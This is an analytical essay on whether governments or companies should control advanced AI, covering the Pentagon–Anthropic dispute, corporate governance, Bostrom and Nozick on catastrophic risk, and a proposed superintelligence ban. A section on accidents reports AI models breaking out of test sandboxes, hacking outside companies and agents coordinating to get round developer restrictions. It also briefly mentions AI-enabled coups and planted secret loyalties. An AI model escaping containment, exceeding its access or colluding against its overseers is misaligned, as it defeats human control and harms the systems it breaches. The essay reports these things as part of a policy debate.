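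His distinction does not show that Anthropic's limits were democratic, since nobody elected Amodei. Whether companies should hold such vetoes is a separate question. Supporters of the administration could reply that voters chose the president, that Congress passed both supply-chain laws, and that judges reviewed how Hegseth used them. But when a government can punish a company for airing a disagreement, the public is less likely to learn that the disagreement exists. Many Americans first learned from Anthropic's refusal that the Pentagon wanted no contractual limits on these uses.

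Ball also predicted that the designation would make American AI a riskier investment and raise the industry's costs. But Anthropic's valuation had passed $900 billion by September, a figure the D.C. Circuit cited when it doubted that the designation had done the company unusual harm. Lin had already answered a similar argument from the government by noting that her March injunction had blocked the most damaging measures, so Anthropic's success did not show what effect those measures would have had if left in force.

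### Shares, licences and release dates

The administration has gained influence over other technology companies with much less conflict. In June 2025 it let the Japanese company Nippon Steel buy U.S. Steel for about $15 billion, but only after receiving the special share it later used to keep the Illinois plant open. The share also lets the president veto moving the company's headquarters from Pittsburgh or transferring production abroad. The government paid nothing for the share because it offered permission for the sale in exchange.

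The government acquired its stake in the chipmaker Intel after Trump demanded on 7 August 2025 that its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his past investments in Chinese companies. Tan met Trump a few days later, and on 22 August Intel agreed to sell the government just under 10 percent of its shares for $8.9 billion. The money came from grants that the government had already awarded to Intel but not yet paid. Trump then stopped calling for Tan to resign.

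The way the government acquired its stake in Intel is more worrying than the voting rights that came with it. Intel depended on federal money, and the president had just told its chief executive to resign, so the company was in a poor position to refuse. On paper, the stake gives officials little control, because the government has no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. A civil libertarian might consider those terms harmless, and taxpayers will benefit if the shares rise.

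Export licences gave the government similar leverage. The same month, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain AI chips sold in China in return for licences to export them. Congress had created export controls to protect national security, not to raise money, and a payment does not reduce the security risk of exporting a chip.

The Intel deal shows that a president can obtain shares in a company without a new law if the company needs something from him. When TIME asked Trump about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he said "I might", which raises the possibility of similar deals with frontier AI developers. Sanders's plan for public shareholdings would at least need a vote in Congress.

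Frontier AI companies increasingly need the government's goodwill when they release a model. Anthropic negotiated with the government over its Mythos model even while suing it. In April 2026 Anthropic briefed senior officials before offering the model to anyone outside the company, and it later gave agencies access. Amodei met White House officials on 17 April, and the press reported that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to use the model. Lin cited these dealings as another reason to doubt that the government feared sabotage.

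Cooperation of this kind can be sensible, because a model that is good at finding security flaws could help criminals, and officials may know which systems need repair first. But the secret reviews that VandeHei describes would be hard to challenge in court, because a developer that delays a model after a private phone call has no formal decision to show a judge. Anthropic could challenge its designation because Hegseth had signed a decision that cited a law and gave reasons.

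The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is more open. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the accord with Trump on 29 September. On 3 December, Reuters reported that the companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

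The accord is voluntary, and an auditor's visit is hardly coercion. Large companies may also prefer voluntary commitments to the binding rules that Democrats are planning. But Anthropic signed only four days after losing in the D.C. Circuit, when every signatory could see how a dispute with the administration might harm a company. Companies that depend on military business would also find the accord's standards difficult to refuse if the Pentagon made them a condition of its contracts, as it did with "any lawful use".

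### Coercion without ownership

These events support the objectors' prediction that officials will use control over AI companies to punish resistance. Lin found that the administration tried to damage a company for criticising it in public, while the D.C. Circuit thought the administration had only excluded a supplier that rejected an essential term. The court did not endorse Hegseth's wider ban, but its ruling still leaves Anthropic shut out of contractors' military work as well as the Pentagon's own systems.

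The government did all this without owning any shares in Anthropic. It relied on being a large customer, security laws and other companies' fear that they might be next. Trade associations told Lin that their members worried about similar treatment without any prior findings or process. Libertarians who oppose only nationalisation would leave all these powers in place. Even a very small state has to buy equipment for its army, so objectors also need rules on how it may treat suppliers that say no.

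Private ownership did give Anthropic ways to resist. Amodei could refuse in public without a minister's permission, the company had other customers, and it could sue. If the head of a state-owned laboratory refused the same demand, the government could replace them that day, and the successor could train the two prohibitions out of the model or delete them from its terms.

This comparison suggests that nationalisation would make resistance harder, but the events of 2026 do not test that directly. Washington came closest to taking control of Anthropic when Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, but he did not carry out the threat before the lawsuits began. A publicly owned developer might also face checks that Anthropic does not, such as public-records laws and regular questioning by Congress, and one dispute with one administration cannot show how well those checks would work.

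Anthropic's resistance did not deny the government the technology either. Like Nixon in 1973, the Pentagon needed only one willing partner, and OpenAI reached its own agreement within hours of the break. In a message to his staff, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in that agreement as "safety theater."

The case is also stronger evidence about the coercion of companies than about the coercion of citizens. Pentagon officials denied that they wanted Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and Ball believed that they mainly objected in principle to limits set by a private company. Lin's findings do not show that the armed forces used Claude for either purpose. The objectors most fear a government that uses AI to control its own population, and a dispute over contract terms cannot show whether this government would.

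## Whether private control is any safer

By refusing the Pentagon's terms, Anthropic, a private company, was trying to limit how the American armed forces could use AI. Some people who distrust the government find this no more reassuring than state control. They point out that somebody has to control advanced AI, and that keeping it from the state may leave it with a few companies whose leaders nobody elected. This is probably the most serious reply to those who object to state control.

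Even Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, partly agrees. In a January essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wrote about the danger of authoritarian governments and then called AI companies "the next tier of risk". In Anthropic's June essay asking for a government veto, he recalled that companies such as the East India Company had captured states or come to resemble them. He doubted that anyone could safely entrust AI entirely to either governments or companies. This admission does not help Anthropic commercially, although he went on to offer its own governance as a model.

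AI companies already make some decisions that people would normally expect a government to make. Anthropic at first restricted access to its Mythos model so that operators of important computer systems could strengthen their defences against hacking. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* calls this a useful precedent, but notes that it let a few private actors decide who could have strategically important technology.

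In 2026 researchers criticised an Anthropic policy that could secretly worsen a model's answers when users seemed to be training a rival AI system. Anthropic reversed the policy. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski objects less to the policy than to Anthropic's assumption that it was entitled to set it.

### Who controls the leading companies

Three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the strongest models that the public can use. Few others could afford to join them, because training a new frontier model costs billions of dollars, according to Konwinski. The three are not fully independent of one another, because Google owns part of Anthropic. At the price Anthropic set for its shares in November, Google's stake was worth more than $100 billion, and so was Amazon's, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation,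 but has pared gains since* (2026).

Within each company, even fewer people are in charge. Google's founders have long held a majority of the votes at its parent company, Alphabet. Since 2025 a non-profit foundation has appointed OpenAI's directors. The stock-market listing of SpaceX, which now develops the Grok models, concentrated power with Elon Musk, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

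Anthropic has the most elaborate arrangement. Its *Form S-1* (2026), which it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, sets out five classes of stock.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9 percent in total | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1 percent on most matters | No |
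| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Other employees | Limited matters only | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

A majority of the seven co-founders decides how to vote the F share, so any four of them can win a general shareholder vote, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. Each co-founder owns about 3.2 percent of the Class A stock after the listing, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so those four would together hold roughly 13 percent. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, calculates that the co-founders would keep control even if they gave away 98 percent of their shares. They have pledged to give away 80 percent. If they cannot form a majority, the F share follows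 the public's votes. The F share disappears once the founders' company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days.

The trust is the main check on the founders. Its members, who are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, include Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chair, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national-security think tank. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the trust cannot dismiss Dario Amodei directly, but it could replace directors until a majority of the board was willing to dismiss him. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and thinks its members are better suited to general governance than to AI safety. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic has used an exemption from Nasdaq's rules to put its president, Dario's sister Daniela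 Amodei, on the committee that nominates directors.

These rules exist to protect Anthropic's mission from investors who might put profit first. They make it difficult for Amazon to force the company to release an unsafe model, but also for any other outside shareholder to stop the founders from releasing one.

### How companies and governments compare

The objectors are clearly right about the use of force, since a company has no police force and cannot imprison anyone. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) also supports them. It judges that if AI improved so fast that the first organisation to build AGI could dominate everyone else, a private company would be less likely to reach that position than a government project. The company's own government starts with far more force, can monitor the company, and can take it over or threaten to, while a government project has no such authority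 above it at home.

It is also easier to leave a company than a country, and a customer who dislikes Claude can cancel their subscription. But many people deal with an AI system only because their bank or employer chose it, and they can't cancel it themselves. People also need to know they have a reason to leave. A researcher whose answers Anthropic had secretly made worse might have thought the model was just bad at the task.

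Customers can punish a company within months by switching to a competitor, while voters usually have to wait years for an election. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, and Mowshowitz thinks this was partly because people disliked several of its models and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. Revenue still grew by 47 percent in three months, so the punishment was mild. Customers are also less likely to punish a company for harming somebody else. A landlord may keep paying for a model that screens tenants cheaply even if it treats them unfairly.

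Companies are more exposed to lawsuits than governments are. Nobody can sue the federal government for damages unless Congress has allowed it, but Meta has no such immunity. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, according to The Straits Times, after years of resisting shareholders who raised the subject. But the Constitution restrains officials much more than it restrains companies. An official who cut off a critic's access to a public chatbot would probably violate the First Amendment, while a company can generally refuse to serve its critics.

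Neither companies nor governments are reliably open. Governments classify information, and public-records laws do not cover private companies. Selling shares to the public forces a company to reveal more. Anthropic, for example, had to explain who controls it, and its amended filing disclosed about $895 billion in commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. But these disclosures are for investors, who may not ask the same questions as the people a model affects.

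Companies do worst at removing leaders. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying it had lost confidence in him. Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI's own staff, who held valuable shares, campaigned for his return. He returned within five days, and two of the three directors who had dismissed him resigned, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. American voters can replace a president after four years, and the Constitution bars anyone from winning a third presidential election. The public has no vote on who runs an AI company, and no law limits how long its head can serve.

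### Who would rule if a company won

Although a company is easier to restrain, Forethought weakly prefers that a government, ideally with democratic allies, lead the first AGI project. Corporate governance was not designed or tested for controlling political power. A company might train its AGI to obey its chief executive, which would probably lead to autocracy. If it instead trained the AGI to follow the company's usual rules, the chief executive could still outwit the board, collude with it or ignore it. Even if the rules held, a few large shareholders would have the final say. Democratic governments, by contrast, have experience of controlling political power and a much better claim to hold it.

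Anthropic's share structure gives Amazon and Google no general voting rights, which partly addresses the worry about shareholders. But final authority would then lie with seven founders and a handful of trustees, an even smaller group.

Forethought also expects that a government would step in before a private company became so powerful. The result would be a hurried government project without allies, so planning one in advance seems better. Objectors might answer that planning a project makes it more likely to happen.

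The case for restraining a company rests on the chance that an organisation escapes everyone's control, while the case for a government project rests on the chance that its rule would then become a dictatorship. If a company were a third as likely as a government project to escape control, leaving AI with the company would be safer unless its rule were more than three times as likely to become a dictatorship. Forethought estimates neither probability. It also stresses that its preference concerns only this scenario, and that other considerations could outweigh it.

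### Would a state tolerate an independent company?

The technology analyst Ben Thompson thinks a state would never let a company become so powerful. His argument, in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, begins with international law, which he calls fake because no one can enforce it. In practice, countries can do whatever others cannot stop. The United States can bomb Iran but not North Korea, because North Korea has nuclear weapons.

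In January, Amodei likened selling advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson takes this comparison literally and argues that if AI is that powerful, a company that controls it and dictates terms to the armed forces is building a power base to rival theirs. He concludes that unless Anthropic accepts a subordinate position and lets Congress and the president decide how its models are used, the government will destroy the company or remove Amodei. He admits that today's models are nowhere near powerful enough to rival the military, and says he does not want Anthropic destroyed.

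Thompson distinguishes his argument from that of Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril and, like Hegseth, appeals to democracy. Thompson agrees with Luckey, but his own argument is about force and does not depend on democracy, so it would apply equally to the Chinese government and a Chinese company. It may therefore be right about what governments will do, but it cannot show that people would be safer as a result.

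Events since then fit neither option. Anthropic kept its two limits, won one court case, lost another and continued working with officials over Mythos. When it listed its shares in November, investors valued it at around $2 trillion, and Amodei promised not to "bend to either business or political pressure", quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Thompson could reply that the government will force the choice only when AI becomes a real military rival, which is the situation he is writing about.

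Objectors can also argue from Thompson's own premise that if a government can crush any company it considers a threat, the government is the power that most needs restraining. Thompson does not propose nationalisation. He wants new laws and stronger oversight to deal with AI surveillance, and he favours open models because a few closed ones would give their owners too much power.

### When companies and the state work together

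Thompson expects a powerful company and the state to become rivals, but the AI Now Institute, a think tank critical of concentration in the AI industry, describes them as partners. It argues that technology leaders depend on the government to grow even as they complain that it stifles innovation. Officials have given a few large companies exclusive contracts and land deals, and OpenAI, Oracle and Meta are seeking long-term partnerships with the Trump administration to build data centres. The justification is that America must stay ahead of other countries. AI Now says this reduces competition and leaves smaller companies with fewer chances.

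AI Now also notes that the administration deleted blog posts from Lina Khan's time as head of the Federal Trade Commission, many of them about open-source AI and consumer protection. The deletions are fairly weak evidence, since new governments often remove their predecessors' web pages. The contracts and land matter much more, because they change which companies can compete.

*The Threats of AI Come from the State*, a libertarian article in Mises Wire, describes a similar partnership from the other end of the political spectrum. Palantir sells surveillance software to federal agencies, Anthropic joined Palantir and Amazon to offer its models to intelligence and defence agencies, and Meta has made its models available to the government. But AI Now emphasises how companies use the government to protect their position, whereas Mises Wire accepts that companies win favours but insists that the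 state "holds the reins".

Both accounts are partly true. The Pentagon could threaten Anthropic with billions of dollars in lost revenue, and Anthropic could make no comparable threat. But the government also wants data centres and advanced models that only a few companies can provide, which gives those companies a strong bargaining position. Which side has more leverage probably varies by deal.

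A partnership between the government and a company can combine the state's force with the company's freedom from constitutional limits, as when agencies buy location data from brokers instead of getting a warrant. A company that depends on federal contracts also has less reason to refuse an improper request. For someone worried about power, a company's independence from the government therefore matters as well as who owns it.

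### If one company pulled far ahead

Libertarians answer that companies lack armies, and today that is a strong argument. If the head of an AI company tried to seize power this year, the police could arrest them and cut off the electricity to their data centres. But this depends on the government noticing the danger in time and having forces that the company does not control. A chief executive could try to plant the secret loyalties that Forethought describes. If the armed forces bought their robots and software from the leading company, they might also be relying on that company's products to restrain it.

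Libertarians also expect rivals to catch up, and Anthropic's difficult third quarter shows how quickly customers' preferences can change. But a lead could become more valuable if AI took over AI research. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve itself, and the company warns it will lose to its rivals if this does not happen.

Suppose a company is six months ahead when its AI starts to make research ten times as fast. By the time its nearest rival reaches the same point, the leader will have made five years of progress at the old rate. The rival is still six months behind on the calendar, but its AI is much further behind than before. Anthropic's June essay suggests that a country three years behind in AI might be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. The gap depends heavily on the size of the speed-up. If research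 only became twice as fast, the leader would make one year of progress in those six months. The AIs doing the research would also be unable to resign and take their ideas to a competitor, as human researchers often do.

A large lead would weaken several other restraints on a company. Customers would have no comparable alternative, and officials who needed the best model would hesitate to punish its developer. Mises Wire suggests that AI could help citizens check their governments by analysing budgets and explaining new laws. But it acknowledges that this depends on access, which a dominant company could restrict as easily as a state could.

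The last libertarian answer is that corporate power depends heavily on government favours. Mises Wire notes that federal agencies paid for early research on neural networks, the technology behind today's models, and that the leading AI companies have benefited from public grants and infrastructure. This is a good reason to oppose exclusive contracts and land deals. Ending these favours would offer less protection against a company that was already far ahead, because it would keep its chips, models and data. To reduce its power, the government might have to break it up or make it share its technology, which many libertarians oppose.

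The East India Company is a good test of this answer. Its power began with a government favour, a royal charter of 1600 that gave it a monopoly on English trade with Asia. By the early nineteenth century it ruled much of India, collected taxes there and had an army about twice the size of Britain's. Parliament ended its monopoly on trade with India in 1813, but the company went on governing for another 45 years. After the rebellion of 1857 the British government took over its territories and army, and Indians could not vote for that government either.

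## The argument from catastrophic risk, and what enforcement would require

Some supporters of state control worry less about who would rule with advanced AI than about the possibility that it could kill everyone. They can accept nearly everything the objectors say about the abuse of power and still favour state control, because people can recover from oppressive rule but not from extinction. India, for example, eventually freed itself from both the East India Company and the British government.

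A free society mostly deals with harm after it has happened. Courts award damages, customers leave, and engineers learn from the accident. If AI helped a small group start a deadly pandemic, or permanently escaped its developers' control, there might be no chance to do any of this. Developers have little reason to hold back, since a less careful rival might overtake them. Somebody must therefore be able to stop any dangerous project before it causes harm, even if the people running it never agreed to the rules. Only a state can do that, because it has the monopoly on force that libertarians distrust.

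This argument does not require the danger to be likely. A project with a 1 percent chance of killing all 8 billion people would cause 80 million deaths on average, roughly the toll of the Second World War.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. He hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

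The "semi-anarchic default condition" describes roughly how the world works now. States cannot watch people closely enough to reliably stop an individual or small group from breaking the law. No world body can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security is at stake. And people's motives vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly as a result.

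Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Secrecy would have failed, because other scientists would have rediscovered the method. In reality a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. He considers this lucky, and distinguishes four ways humanity could be unlucky in future.

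| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Bombs made from glass, metal and a battery | Preventive policing |
| 2a | Powerful actors, usually states, have strong reasons to cause it | A nuclear first strike that the enemy cannot answer | Global governance |
| 2b | Very many people each do a little damage | Much worse global warming | Global governance, plus ordinary enforcement |
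| 0 | Everyone goes ahead in good faith, unaware of a hidden danger | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Caution, if nobody less careful follows |

AI could fit more than one row. An open-weight model that helped anyone design a pandemic virus would resemble the easy bomb. A race between countries or companies would be closer to type 2a. As an example of such a race, Bostrom imagines that the Manhattan Project's scientists had found a 1 percent chance that a nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere, and had needed ten more years to be sure. Their leaders might have gone ahead anyway because they feared Hitler would get the bomb first.

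Bostrom considers drastic policing because punishment cannot deter everyone. Suppose one person in a million would use a weapon of mass destruction whatever the penalty. If 10,000 people could build one, the chance of an attack would be about 1 percent. If 10 million people could, there would be about ten attackers on average, and the chance of none would be roughly 1 in 22,000. Changing people's minds would not help much either. Bostrom thinks halving the number of would-be attackers might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows whether it would take one attacker or thousands to devastate civilisation.

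He therefore describes a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears cameras and microphones around the neck. Software analyzes the recordings and alerts officers to anything suspicious. He calculates that this would cost $140 a year per person, less than 1 percent of world output. But policing cannot help when states themselves are the danger, or when one state refuses to police its citizens, so he also considers a global authority that could compel states. People might never be able to leave or remove such an authority.

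Bostrom claims only that nobody should be confident his hypothesis is false. He declines to judge whether such surveillance would be worthwhile overall, and warns that it could protect despots from rebellion. He also suggests narrower measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that laboratories don't need their own synthesis machines. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

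The hypothesis gives less support to a national AI project than to a ban. If the danger comes from a race between states, a government that closed its private laboratories and built its own superintelligence would still be in the race. Bostrom suggests that stronger control at home has made wars bloodier by helping states conscript soldiers, collect taxes and spread propaganda.

### What libertarian principles allow

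Libertarians often say that people may do as they like unless they violate somebody's rights. The philosopher Robert Nozick, who defended a minimal state in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), saw that risk makes this rule hard to apply. Nobody could drive a car if even the smallest chance of harming someone violated their rights. But if only actual harm counted, a man could play Russian roulette on a stranger as long as the gun didn't fire. Nozick admitted he could hardly imagine a principled way for the natural-rights tradition to decide which probabilities are too high.

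Nozick rejected a general rule that people may take risks as long as they pay for any damage. Some acts frighten people even when they know they would be compensated, and no payment can make up for some injuries. He concluded that people may prohibit an activity that is too risky, but must compensate anyone whom the ban seriously disadvantages. If they stop someone with epilepsy from driving, for instance, they should help with the extra cost of getting around, because that driver might never have hurt anyone. They owe the man with the revolver nothing, because Russian roulette is not a normal part of life.

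Supporters of licensing point out that nobody could pay for a catastrophe, and extinction is the extreme case. If preventing one death is worth $10 million, a round figure close to those that American agencies use, the loss of 8 billion people comes to $80 quadrillion. This is about 40,000 times the $2 trillion at which investors valued Anthropic in November. Shareholders can lose only what their shares are worth, so they would bear a tiny fraction of the damage they risked. Insurance could not close the gap. A fair premium for even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would be $80 billion, and nobody would be left to pay the claim or receive it. (Liability can still discourage smaller accidents, and many objectors want to strengthen it.)

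Nozick's principles therefore permit a ban on sufficiently dangerous AI, but they don't determine how dangerous AI must be to justify one. He also deliberately left open whether rights may be violated to prevent what he called "catastrophic moral horror".

Some libertarians with more radical views have accepted exceptions too. Murray Rothbard wanted to abolish the state, but in his 1963 essay *War, Peace, and the State* he urged nuclear disarmament and condemned any use or threat of nuclear weapons as a crime, because nobody can aim them only at the guilty. Michael Huemer, an anarchist philosopher, denies in *The Problem of Political Authority* (2013) that governments have any special right to obedience. But he thinks a passenger in a sinking lifeboat may force the others to bail water if everyone would otherwise drown, though this does not entitle the passenger to run their lives afterwards.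 By the same reasoning, a government might be justified in stopping a dangerous training run without gaining any right to decide what chatbots say about trade policy.

Unlike these works by Rothbard and Huemer, Zvi Mowshowitz's 2023 essay *The Dial of Progress* is about AI. Mowshowitz wants far fewer restrictions on housing, energy and much else, but makes an exception for advanced AI because he thinks it could kill everyone.

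A libertarian who accepts such exceptions still has to judge how likely a catastrophe is, and whether a government would make it less likely. Bostrom expects even people who deeply distrust surveillance to accept much more of it if it were necessary to prevent the destruction of whole regions. Most of the disagreement is about whether that much surveillance is necessary.

### Evidence from accidents and misuse

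In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. They also got into four other publicly available services. More than 1,000 AI agents had exchanged tens of thousands of messages and worked together to get around OpenAI's restrictions, and the company took nearly two weeks to notice, according to Sen. Bernie Sanders's office in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests. Meta admitted that one of its models had hacked another company after a misconfigured test gave it internet access.

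These incidents show that leading developers can lose control of their systems without realising it. They all happened during testing, so rules that apply only when a company releases a model would have come too late. But the damage was far from catastrophic, and a government laboratory with equally poor isolation could have had the same accidents and might also have classified the details. The incidents are therefore a better argument for inspecting developers than for nationalising them.

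The evidence on deliberate misuse is also serious but limited. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations, with the AI doing 80 to 90 percent of the work. A few of the attacks succeeded before Anthropic noticed and closed the accounts. Anthropic could cut the hackers off because Claude ran on its servers, but nobody could have done so if they had been running an open-weight model on their own computers. But a government backed the hackers, so the case gives little reason to trust governments with AI.

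Biological weapons come closest to Bostrom's easy bomb. Sanders's office points out that researchers have used AI to create new viruses, and warns that bioweapons could kill tens of millions. In one such experiment, published in 2025 by scientists at Stanford and the Arc Institute, the viruses infected only bacteria, and the team had excluded viruses that infect people from the model's training data. In May 2025, Anthropic put stronger safeguards on its Claude Opus 4 model because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make such weapons. That was a sensible reason for caution, but Anthropic had not shown how large the danger was.

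Some people who work on advanced AI think the danger is very large. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, said in support of a bill to ban superintelligence that the most likely outcome of the current path is an "existential catastrophe for humanity" (quoted in Fortune, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''*, 2026).

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Both the House and Senate versions are in committee. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the bill defines superintelligence as either a system that outperforms people in most cognitive tasks or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. An early summary by the Office of Sen. Bernie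 Sanders, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also covered systems that "match" people. The sponsors' later release, which Orlando Advocate published as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, says "exceeds", which would leave room for human-level AI.

The bill also bans systems with any "superintelligence precursor characteristic". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the ability to deceive people, modify the system's own functions, or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

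A proposed pause on advanced AI would begin at once and cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. The head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust this threshold every year. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, developers could not train, modify or fine-tune these systems or deploy unreleased ones. Taken literally, this ban would also stop a developer from retraining a model to fix a safety fault.

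The pause would end once the department was fully staffed and had written its rules. A president who opposed AI could therefore prolong it by leaving posts empty. After the pause, companies would need a federal charter, and would have to submit plans before starting development and get approval before releasing a model.

The sponsors argue that AI companies have already conceded the need for such a law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each said they would halt or delay development if it became too dangerous, but the sponsors say none has taken meaningful steps to do so. Casar says the most advanced AI is "less regulated than the average food truck" and that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments that reflect each company's own tolerance for risk.

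Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) makes the libertarian case against the bill, objecting that it appears to ban systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. One precursor trait is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. The sponsors say that today's models can automate such research and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, which is another listed trait. By the sponsors' description, the bill would outlaw AI that leading laboratories have already built.

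This objection to the drafting is strong. Casar has said the bill would not pause all AI, and he hopes the technology will produce medical breakthroughs. But the same model might both help discover drugs and speed up AI research. In November he suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. That would be narrower, but Congress would have to define the term, which appears once in the current bill without a definition.

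The objection to banning systems for what they could do is weaker. Governments ban private nuclear weapons before anyone detonates one, and Nozick accepted that people may prohibit an activity because of its risk. Reason therefore needs to show that today's precursor traits are not dangerous enough to justify a ban, which is a question of fact rather than principle.

Blaze Media's opinion article *Bern notice* accepts that the dangers deserve serious attention but warns that the proposed AI department would become political, because its secretary would sit in the president's cabinet. A secretary of AI could punish a company by delaying its charter, without needing the supply-chain laws that Hegseth used against Anthropic. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the department could also order developers to disconnect a system from the internet or disable it.

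### How a government would enforce a ban

Enforcement would probably begin with chips. Nvidia designs most of the chips that developers use to train frontier AI, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, so a government could require a record of every sale. A trusted server could then check that a chip was still where its owner said by sending it a coded message and timing the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. A chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within about 1,000 kilometres of the server, because the signal has to go there and back.

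Sales records would not catch every chip. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, despite American export controls.

Developers would also have to report large training runs. President Biden ordered this in 2023 for runs above 10²⁶ operations, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Officials could compare the reports with chip sales and electricity use. They could also require cloud companies to identify customers who rent many chips, much as banks must identify people who open accounts.

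Inspectors would then visit data centres. In a 2023 proposal by the researcher Yonadav Shavit, chips would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model they were training. The developer would log the training, and inspectors would rerun small parts of it to check that the log was accurate. They could examine a sample of the chips rather than all of them. If 1 percent of the chips in a data centre were secretly training a forbidden model, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them 95 percent of the time. But the same chips also handle private conversations, so the inspectors' tools would have to reveal the training without exposing what users had typed.

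Open-weight models would be much harder to control. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes and fits on a drive the size of a pack of cards. A government can tell companies to stop publishing such models, but it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. The bill's ban on precursor traits covers possession as well as development. To enforce the ban on possession against individuals, officials would have to find out what people keep on their own computers.

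Certain company decision-makers, and people with no connection to a company, could also face up to 20 years in prison for reckless violations. Companies could lose their charters and forfeit property. Punishing recklessness makes sense because no developer intends to lose control of an AI system, so a law against intentional violations alone would miss the accident that supporters fear most. But recklessness usually means ignoring a known risk, so a hobbyist who had read that a downloaded model could speed up AI research might be open to prosecution. Nozick would also want compensation for people who lost their livelihoods, but the sponsors' summary doesn't mention any.

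### Whether enforcement must become mass surveillance

Enforcing a ban on dangerous AI would not at present require the government to watch everyone, though objectors often predict that it would end that way. A run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 29,000 chips for 100 days and draw some 40 megawatts of electricity, if each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's leading chip of 2023 could manage. Few buildings can supply that much power, and all of them belong to organisations that expect to deal with officials. American courts already let inspectors enter some closely regulated businesses, such as gun dealers and mines, without a warrant, while the police generally need one to search a home. A law that covered only the largest data centres could be enforced by inspecting businesses, without searching homes.

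But researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. If the amount needed falls threefold each year, it falls by a factor of 243 in five years. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would then take about 4 × 10²³, which 120 of the same chips could do in 100 days. At $2 an hour for each chip, the rent would fall from about $140 million to less than $600,000. A model that takes 10²⁵ operations today, the bill's threshold, would need only 12 chips for the same 100 days, and those fit in two ordinary servers.

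The best-known measurement is close to this illustration. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues found that the computing needed to reach a given level of language performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, or fallen by a factor of 2.8 a year. Their range was 5 to 14 months, so after five years a model that now takes 29,000 chips might need as few as 7 or as many as 1,500.

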